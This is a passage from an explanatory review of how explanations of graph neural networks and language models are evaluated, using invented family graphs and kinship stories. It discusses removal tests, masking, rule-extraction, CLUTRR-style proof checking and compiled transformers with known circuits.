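*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) provides some evidence that tests of necessity and sufficiency agree with answer keys. On three datasets with known explanations, a score combining the two properties ranked methods in much the same order as F1 and accuracy did. This agreement would be surprising if networks generally didn't rely on the known explanations. But two scores can rank methods alike and still differ on many individual predictions.

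### How redundant family links hide a dependence

Family graphs are full of alternative evidence, which makes removal tests hard to interpret. Suppose a network's score for Maria's grandparent link is

$$4 \max(a, b) - 2$$

where a is 1 if both parent links are present and 0 otherwise. Likewise, b is 1 if the graph contains (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang) and (Wolfgang, grandparent, Johann Georg). With everything in place, the score is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Removing the parent links changes nothing, and neither does removing the links through Wolfgang. Removing both routes lowers the probability to 0.12.

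Removing one route at a time would make both seem irrelevant, although the prediction depends on having at least one of them. It is also unclear what a faithful explanation should return, because either route is enough on its own. An answer key that accepts only the parent links would be arbitrary.

Retraining adds to the problem because the new model can learn to use whatever remains. Suppose the original network used only the parent links. After they are removed, retraining could strengthen the route through Wolfgang, and Johann Georg would still rank first. The experiment would then show that the data contains a substitute, which the original network never used.

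A researcher could avoid this problem by generating families in which only one route leads to each grandparent, much as Faber and colleagues scored only nodes with a single shortest path. Removing the parent links would then leave no other legitimate route, although a network could still use popularity or other shortcuts.

### When removal creates an unfamiliar graph

Researchers can avoid retraining by removing links from the graph and running the trained network again. This keeps the model the same, but the model may behave strangely on a graph unlike those it has seen.

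The RGCN's formula shows one way that removing a link can change more than the information the link carried. If Maria has two parents in the graph, Anna and Leopold, the network multiplies each parent's contribution by one half. Removing Leopold's link doubles Anna's contribution if the program recalculates this factor. If the program keeps the factor at one half, the total contribution from parents becomes unusually small.

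In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) study the shrinking effect, which they call scale drift. In a graph network, each link carries a message, the list of numbers one entity contributes to another's vector. Multiplying the message by a mask value ρ multiplies its squared length by ρ². If one link carries half of a layer's total squared length, masking it completely leaves at most half of the total, and the shortfall accumulates over later layers. A prediction may then change because the numbers have become too small, regardless of what the masked link contributed.

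Their alternative replaces part of each message m with random noise ε of the same length:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; \varepsilon$$

The message is intact when ρ is 1 and pure noise when ρ is 0. Because the noise points in a random direction, the expected squared length is the same at every value of ρ.

To find out whether masking itself does damage, Luo and colleagues perturbed molecule graphs in two ways. They preserved either the known explanation or a random set of links of matching size, and weakened the rest. If the network relied on the known explanation, its prediction should survive much better when those links are intact. These are the average losses in the original prediction, on a normalised scale:

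| Task | Links preserved | Loss with masking | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Known explanation | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | Random links | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | Known explanation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | Random links | 0.48 | 0.13 |

On Rings-Count, masking did almost as much damage when it preserved the true explanation as when it preserved random links. Noise caused far smaller losses, so Luo and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from masking. Someone who saw only the result for the true explanation might conclude that the explanation was wrong or that the network ignored it.

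However, noise doesn't separate the two sets of links either. On Rings-Max, the prediction was preserved slightly better with random links, and the differences on both tasks are small compared with the variation between results. Noise seems to fix the problem of scale without showing that the network relied on the known explanation. Both tasks concern molecules, so the size of these effects in family graphs is unknown.

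The random links are still a valuable part of the design. *GInX-Eval* (2023) similarly compares explanation methods with the known explanation, random importance values, and an inverted version of the known explanation. If removing the known explanation harms a model no more than removing random links, the answer key may be unsuitable for that model. Checking this before scoring any method would avoid penalising methods for being faithful to the model.

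### Networks that provably apply rules

A cleaner solution is to use networks whose reasons can be worked out exactly. In *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022) introduced monotonic graph networks, which are designed, partly by banning negative weights, so that adding a fact to the graph never removes a prediction. They prove that running such a network gives the same result as one round of applying a set of if-then rules, and they show how to extract those rules from any trained network of this kind.

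Monotonicity makes rules easier to check. If a monotonic network predicts a grandparent link from a graph that contains only two parent links, it must still predict that link when sibling, spouse and other links are added. In an ordinary network, any of those extra links could cancel the prediction.

With these networks, researchers can check an explanation against the model's own rules as well as the family's. For each prediction, they can find which extracted rules apply and which triples satisfy them. If a network had learned the grandparent rule for some links and a shortcut for others, the extracted rules would show it, and a faithful method would get full marks on both. Several rules may still justify the same prediction, so the problem of redundant evidence remains. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini et al., 2025) follows a similar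 principle, using a small graph network whose inner logic is fully known. Other researchers have built transformers that run a known program.

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) asked whether any rule is sound for an ordinary trained RGCN. A rule is sound if, on every possible graph, the network predicts everything the rule derives. The researchers developed methods for extracting sound rules and for proving that certain kinds of rule are not sound. On standard link prediction benchmarks, they verified that their trained RGCNs had no sound rules, even though the networks' accuracy was often high and sometimes nearly perfect.

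A network with negative weights can score well on a test even if the rule is not sound for it. Suppose two parent links together add 3 to a network's score for a grandparent link, a spouse link for the grandchild subtracts 4, and the network predicts every link with a positive score. It would find the grandparents of unmarried people and miss those of married people. If the test covered only the grandparents of unmarried children, the network's accuracy could be perfect, but the grandparent rule would still not be sound.

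Soundness is a strict standard, because a single failure on a bizarre graph violates it. The network in this example does use the parent links for every unmarried person, and an explanation method that returned those links would be right. Morris and colleagues' result therefore rules out the claim that their RGCNs had learned universal rules, but it doesn't show how often the networks used a rule's path on ordinary graphs. The researchers also tried two changes to training that encourage sound rules, and found a trade-off between accuracy and the number of sound rules learned.

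Rule-equivalent networks are excellent for testing whether an explanation method can be faithful, but this trade-off limits what the results show about other networks. A method that succeeds on a network without negative weights may still fail on one where links can cancel each other, as they can in most deployed networks.

### Evaluation without known explanations

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue for doing without known explanations. They argue that an explanation must reflect the model's behaviour, and that a model may have learned patterns that differ from human labels. Known explanations are also unavailable for most private data, such as the financial transactions that banks analyse. Several of the researchers work for the Italian banking group Intesa Sanpaolo, and their software is proprietary, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

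They measure how long a method takes and three other properties. Stability is how similar the explanations are when the same method explains the same prediction repeatedly. Effective compactness is the number of links one must delete, in order of importance, before the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. Pertinence is the share of deletion steps at which the method's order has lowered the model's output further than a random order has, averaged over many random orders.

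The invented network from the discussion of masks shows how pertinence works. It gives Maria's grandparent link a probability of 0.95 with all three links, 0.88 without the sibling link, and 0.27 if either parent link is deleted. A method that ranks a parent link first changes the prediction with one deletion, so its effective compactness is 1, the best possible. A random order also starts with a parent link two times out of three, and so ties with the method. Ties count as failures, so the method's pertinence is only 1/3, below the 0.5 that Nerini and colleagues treat as the random baseline, even though no ranking could do better.

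If the neighbourhood had 17 more links with no effect, the same explanation would have a pertinence of 0.9, because a random order would start with a parent link only 2 times in 20. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can push pertinence below 0.5. In small family neighbourhoods, ties could easily produce a low value even if the method works well.

Their benchmark covers eight methods and about two million explanations, on tasks that include classifying links. In ranking links by importance on those tasks, integrated gradients had an average pertinence of 0.84. This method adds up derivatives as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to its actual value. The plain derivative scored 0.63, GNNExplainer 0.54 and GraphMask, another masking method, 0.31. GNNExplainer's link rankings were barely better than random on average. This contrasts with its perfect recall on the Royalty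 datasets, but that recall came from explanations of about 15 triples, and the networks and datasets were different.

Changing a prediction took many deletions, an average of 48.7 for link classification even with integrated gradients. A model that gives the same answer after losing dozens of its most important links either has a lot of redundant evidence or is insensitive to links altogether, so a two-triple answer key would describe it poorly.

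Evaluation without an answer key has limits too. Nerini and colleagues delete links without retraining, so their results also depend on how the network behaves on unfamiliar graphs. Comparing a method with random deletion orders shows that it found something influential, but not how much it missed. Their measures also can't show whether the model's reasons are sound. If a network predicts Johann Georg because he is the most common grandparent in the data, an explanation that faithfully reports that reason could score perfectly. Nerini and colleagues say they measure consistency with the model and leave the comparison with domain knowledge to future work.

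A researcher could test whether a network has learned the grandparent rule by using generated families with one route to each grandparent. For each prediction, they would disrupt the two parent links, and separately two random links, to see whether only the parent links matter. They could then score how well explanation methods recover the parent links, separating the predictions that depend on those links from those that don't. A program that always returns the parent links would score 100% on both groups, while a faithful method would score high on the dependent predictions and low on the others.

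## Explanations of language models on family stories

Language models take in facts about families as sentences instead of triples, and they can write out the steps that lead to an answer. If a researcher knows the rules behind the text, a program can check those steps much as it would check a returned set of triples. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used test of this kind. A program generates short stories about invented families, and the model has to infer a relation that the story doesn't state.

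### From a family graph to a story

The program creates a family with parent and child links, then applies kinship rules until the graph contains every relation that follows. It picks one relation as the answer and repeatedly replaces a link with two that imply it, until it has as many facts as the researcher asked for. The story includes these facts and leaves out the answer.

Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, give an example with three facts:

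- (Betty, granddaughter, Natasha)
- (Natasha, brother, Gregorio)
- (Gregorio, sister, Florence)

The question is how Florence is related to Betty. Gregorio is the brother of Betty's granddaughter, so he is Betty's grandson. Florence is Gregorio's sister, so she is Betty's granddaughter. The three facts are the known explanation, and the two inferences are the chain of reasoning a model should write.

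The plain version of a story states each fact in one sentence with a fixed form, while the harder version uses wording from crowd workers. For example, Betty picks berries with her son's daughter, Natasha. Gregorio takes his sister Florence to a baseball game, and he and his sister Natasha love their grandmother's visits. Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 paraphrases of one to three facts each, and the program changes the names and joins the paraphrases into longer stories. Trained annotators with unlimited time answered every question correctly, but crowd workers under time pressure got only 40–50% right on stories with more than three facts.

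Free wording can reveal relations that the graph leaves readers to infer. The sentence about the visits mentions that Gregorio has a grandmother, and most readers will assume she is Betty, so they can skip the first inference. That inference could also be wrong. If Gregorio were Natasha's half-brother through her mother, neither he nor Florence would be Betty's grandchild. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) identifies 2,307 CLUTRR questions that avoid ambiguous rules about step-families and in-laws. Only 330 of them also avoid a rule that fails for half-siblings, and all 330 need just two facts.

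### Early tests of written proofs

Gontier and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to write a proof and then an answer. The networks had 2.5 to 3.5 million parameters and learned from 300,000 stories with two, four or six facts. The test stories had two to ten facts, including some lengths that were not in the training data.

The names in the stories spoiled Gontier and colleagues' first attempt at this test. The networks scored about 99% on the story lengths they had trained on and almost 0% on the others. Stories of the same length shared names, and over 99% of the two-fact test proofs were also in the training data. The researchers then replaced the names with 20 interchangeable labels, which cut this overlap to 16%. None of the longer test proofs appeared in full in the training data before or after the change.

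Every proof sentence has the form "since A is … of B, and B is … of C, then A is … of C", so a program can turn it back into triples. A proof is valid only if every step follows a kinship rule and uses facts from the story or earlier steps.

A forward proof starts from the story and ends with the answer, while a backward proof states the answer first and then justifies it. Networks that wrote backward proofs tended to give more accurate answers, but fewer of their proofs were valid. A transformer writes one word at a time, choosing each from only the words before it. The steps of a backward proof come after the answer, so they can't have helped the network find it, even if they are all valid.

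Networks that wrote no proof tended to answer best on the plain stories. Most of the proofs generated for the crowd-written stories were invalid. Gontier and colleagues suggest that networks may write proofs separately from the computation that produces the answer, and warn of "a false sense of explainability".

They plot answer accuracy and proof validity separately, so they don't report how often a right answer came with an invalid proof. The two figures do set a minimum. If a network answers a share a of the questions correctly and writes valid proofs for a share v, then

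$$\text{share right with an invalid proof} \;\ge\; a - v$$

For example, if a model gave right answers to 80% of questions and valid proofs for 50%, at least 30% of questions would have a right answer and an invalid proof. The share could be higher, because some valid proofs may come with wrong answers.

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) looked more closely at individual reasoning steps. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, uses categories instead of families. A typical question gives the facts that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous, and the model must decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Most of the tests use invented categories such as "wumpus", or false statements about real ones, so that a model can't rely on facts about cats from its training data.

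Saparov and He gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models eight solved examples with each new question, in 48 experiments of 400 questions each. A program then parsed every sentence the models wrote into logic and checked whether it followed from earlier ones, whether it skipped a step, and whether it led towards the goal. A sentence such as "Fae is a mammal" may be valid but useless for deciding whether Fae is herbivorous, and Saparov and He call this a misleading step.

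On five-step questions with invented categories, 93.2% of the steps were valid under the rules used in the examples, 2.4% needed an additional rule and 5.9% were invalid (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100%). Whole proofs were valid much less often. When the question listed its facts in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only 54.5% of five-step proofs were valid, even under a lenient definition. Proofs usually failed because of a misleading step. In one case, the model had to decide whether Alex was hot and correctly worked out that Alex was a dumpus. It needed the fact that no dumpus is hot, but followed a different fact about dumpuses. A few steps later it invented a rule, concluded that Alex was feisty and wrongly answered "true".

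When a question has only two possible answers, a model can also be right by luck or by a shortcut. In an early version of the questions, the model got almost every answer right because it only had to check whether the text mentioned the property with or without "not". Saparov and He added a distracting sentence to each question to prevent this shortcut.

They don't report how often a right answer came with an invalid proof either. They compare averages across the 48 experiments and find that answer accuracy agrees well with the most lenient measure of proof accuracy and poorly with the strictest. They conclude that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning. But two averages can match even if some of the right answers and valid proofs belong to different questions. Their definition of a correct proof also allows invalid steps, as long as a chain of other steps reaches the conclusion.

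### Written steps from newer models

Both studies are old for language model research. Saparov and He ran their main experiments in September 2022. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) checked the steps that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote on CLUTRR.

Their program looks up each inference in a table of kinship rules. When it finds a mistake that affects later steps, it corrects the relation, discards everything after it and has the model write the rest again. It repeats this until it finds no more broken rules. These are the percentages of correct answers:

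| Model | 2–3 facts, no repair | 8–10 facts, no repair | 8–10 facts, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 59.9 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 56.9 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 65.9 | 14.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 57.0 | 19.1 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 39.5 | 18.7 | 42.5 |

About three quarters of the mistakes the program found in the two large models were failures to reverse a relation. For instance, a chain from Natasha to Betty needs the word "grandmother", but the word in the story is "granddaughter". Wrong rules accounted for 16% of GPT-5.4's mistakes and 4% of Claude's, compared with 43–49% for the small models. Very few mistakes in any model came from citing a fact that wasn't in the story.

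Even after repair, GPT-5.4 got a quarter of the longest questions wrong. The program checks only whether a conclusion follows, so it can miss a misread fact. It also leaves a step unchanged if the table has no rule for it. Some of the official answers may also be open to dispute, such as those involving half-siblings. Chen and Ma report accuracy and types of mistake, but not how many correct answers had an original step that broke a rule. They could presumably calculate this from the same data, since their program checks both the answers and the steps.

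Reading the story may be harder for some models than combining its facts. The system in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) answers correctly on every story with five to ten relations when it receives the family as a graph. When a 7-billion-parameter language model extracts the graph from the text, the system scores 34.6%, hardly better than the 33.3% the language model scores on its own with step-by-step reasoning. The language model names a relation for 31% of the pairs of people for whom the story gives none. Training the part that reads the text raises the system's score to 64.6%, and the paper acknowledges that frontier reasoning models do better.

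*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new fictional population for every test, so models cannot answer from memory. A short article describes each person's relatives, friends, job and hobby. One question might be "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" A program in the logic language Prolog finds all the correct answers with rules such as "if X has sibling A and A has son Y, then X has nephew Y".

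With step-by-step prompting and a population of 50, the average F1 was 52.4% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 50.7% for GPT-4o, 48.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 34.6% for Gemini-1.5-Flash. Scores were lower on questions that needed more steps. Newer models would probably do better. Gong and colleagues scored only the answers, which is a more important limit for studying explanations than the age of the models. The same Prolog rules could identify the right person at each step, so a researcher could check the written reasoning too.

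In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on PhantomWiki, rewarding them only for their final answers. They then examined the models' written reasoning on two other sets of questions with known intermediate answers. As training went on, the reasoning contained those answers more often.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) warns that rewarding only the final answer can favour invalid steps that happen to lead to it. This is compatible with the claim by Kabra and colleagues, who counted whether the right intermediate answer appeared, not whether it followed from the previous step. A model could name the right sibling and then use the wrong rule to get from the sibling to the nephew.

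### Changing a written step

A valid chain shows that an answer follows from the story, but the model may have found the answer some other way. Similarly, a graph network may predict a grandparent without using the parent links. A transformer could compute that Florence is Betty's granddaughter before it writes the first step. Gontier and colleagues' proof-free networks had to compute their answers without writing any steps.

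Written steps differ from a mask over a graph because the model reads them as it continues, so they can influence what it writes next. Researchers can test for this influence by changing a step. Suppose a model has written that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, and a researcher changes "grandson" to "son" before the model continues. Gregorio's sister Florence should then be Betty's daughter. If the model answers "daughter", it relied on the written step. If it still answers "granddaughter", the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step, or it may have detected the contradiction and used the story instead, which would be good reasoning.

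Gontier and colleagues similarly replaced their networks' own proofs with correct ones. For stories of up to six facts, these networks answered more accurately than networks that used no proofs, so their answers depended on the written proof. But a correct proof contains the answer, and the networks may have copied it. On longer stories, their accuracy fell even though the proofs still contained the answer.

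The repairs by Chen and Ma have the same problem. If the faulty step is the last one, correcting it gives the model the answer. The model also receives a diagnosis of its mistake and another attempt, either of which could help by itself. Chen and Ma acknowledge that their method assumes the written steps influence the answer, and take the improvement as partial support for this. The evidence would be stronger with controls that had the model rewrite the same part without a correction, or replaced a correct step with a wrong one.

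*Less but Sufficient* removes information from the story instead of changing the steps. It tests models on "depleted contexts", which apparently lack a fact the rules need to derive the answer. On the 330 least ambiguous questions, the three largest models generally declined to answer, but Llama-3.1-8B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B still answered 68% and 64% of the time. If a necessary fact was missing, those answers can't have come from a complete chain of facts in the text, even if the written steps looked convincing. The models might still have used the chain when it was complete and guessed only when it wasn't.

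### Transformers with a known computation

Because editing the text doesn't show how a network produced a step, some methods look inside the network for the circuit, meaning the components and connections that produced it. To score such a method, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (2023) provides one by compiling a readable program into the weights of a transformer.

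An invented program for finding great-grandfathers shows the idea. Number Maria 1, Leopold 2, Johann Georg 3 and Franz 4. The input is a list in which each person's position contains the number of their father:

| Position | 1 (Maria) | 2 (Leopold) | 3 (Johann Georg) | 4 (Franz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father's number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 (unknown) |

An attention head is a component that lets one position read from another. If x_i is the number at position i, two heads can compute

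$$g_i = x_{x_i}, \qquad h_i = x_{g_i}$$

Maria's position contains 2, so the first head reads position 2 and finds 3, her grandfather Johann Georg. The second head reads position 3 and finds 4, her great-grandfather Franz. The circuit has four connections: from the input to each head, from the first head to the second, and from the second head to the output.

The transformer may have other heads that do nothing for this task. Suppose a method returns five connections, including three of the four correct ones. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. These are the same scores as for family graphs, but the answer key now describes the network instead of the family, so a match is direct evidence of faithfulness.

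A researcher can also change a step inside this network, for example by overwriting the first head's result with 2, for Leopold. The second head should then read position 2 and return Johann Georg instead of Franz. If the output stayed the same, the second head would not be using the first head's result.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most weights in a compiled network look very different from those produced by ordinary training, so the researchers trained networks to carry out the compiled programs. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, uses swaps like the one above and trains the network to respond as the program would. They report that this produced the intended circuits, whereas an earlier version of the method did not.

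They then compared several ways of finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask, much as GNNExplainer does for a graph. Edge Attribution Patching with integrated gradients estimates the effect of each connection from derivatives. ACDC found the true circuits substantially better than Subnetwork Probing, but there was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and Edge Attribution Patching with integrated gradients.

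Each of these transformers runs one small algorithm, while a language model performs many tasks with the same components. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled networks are less realistic and less efficient than trained ones, and that anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on its small networks will not give faithful results on large ones. A method's success on small networks is less informative about how it will do on a language model, because a language model reading about Florence might at the same time combine the facts, guess from the mention of a grandmother and copy a word from an earlier sentence.
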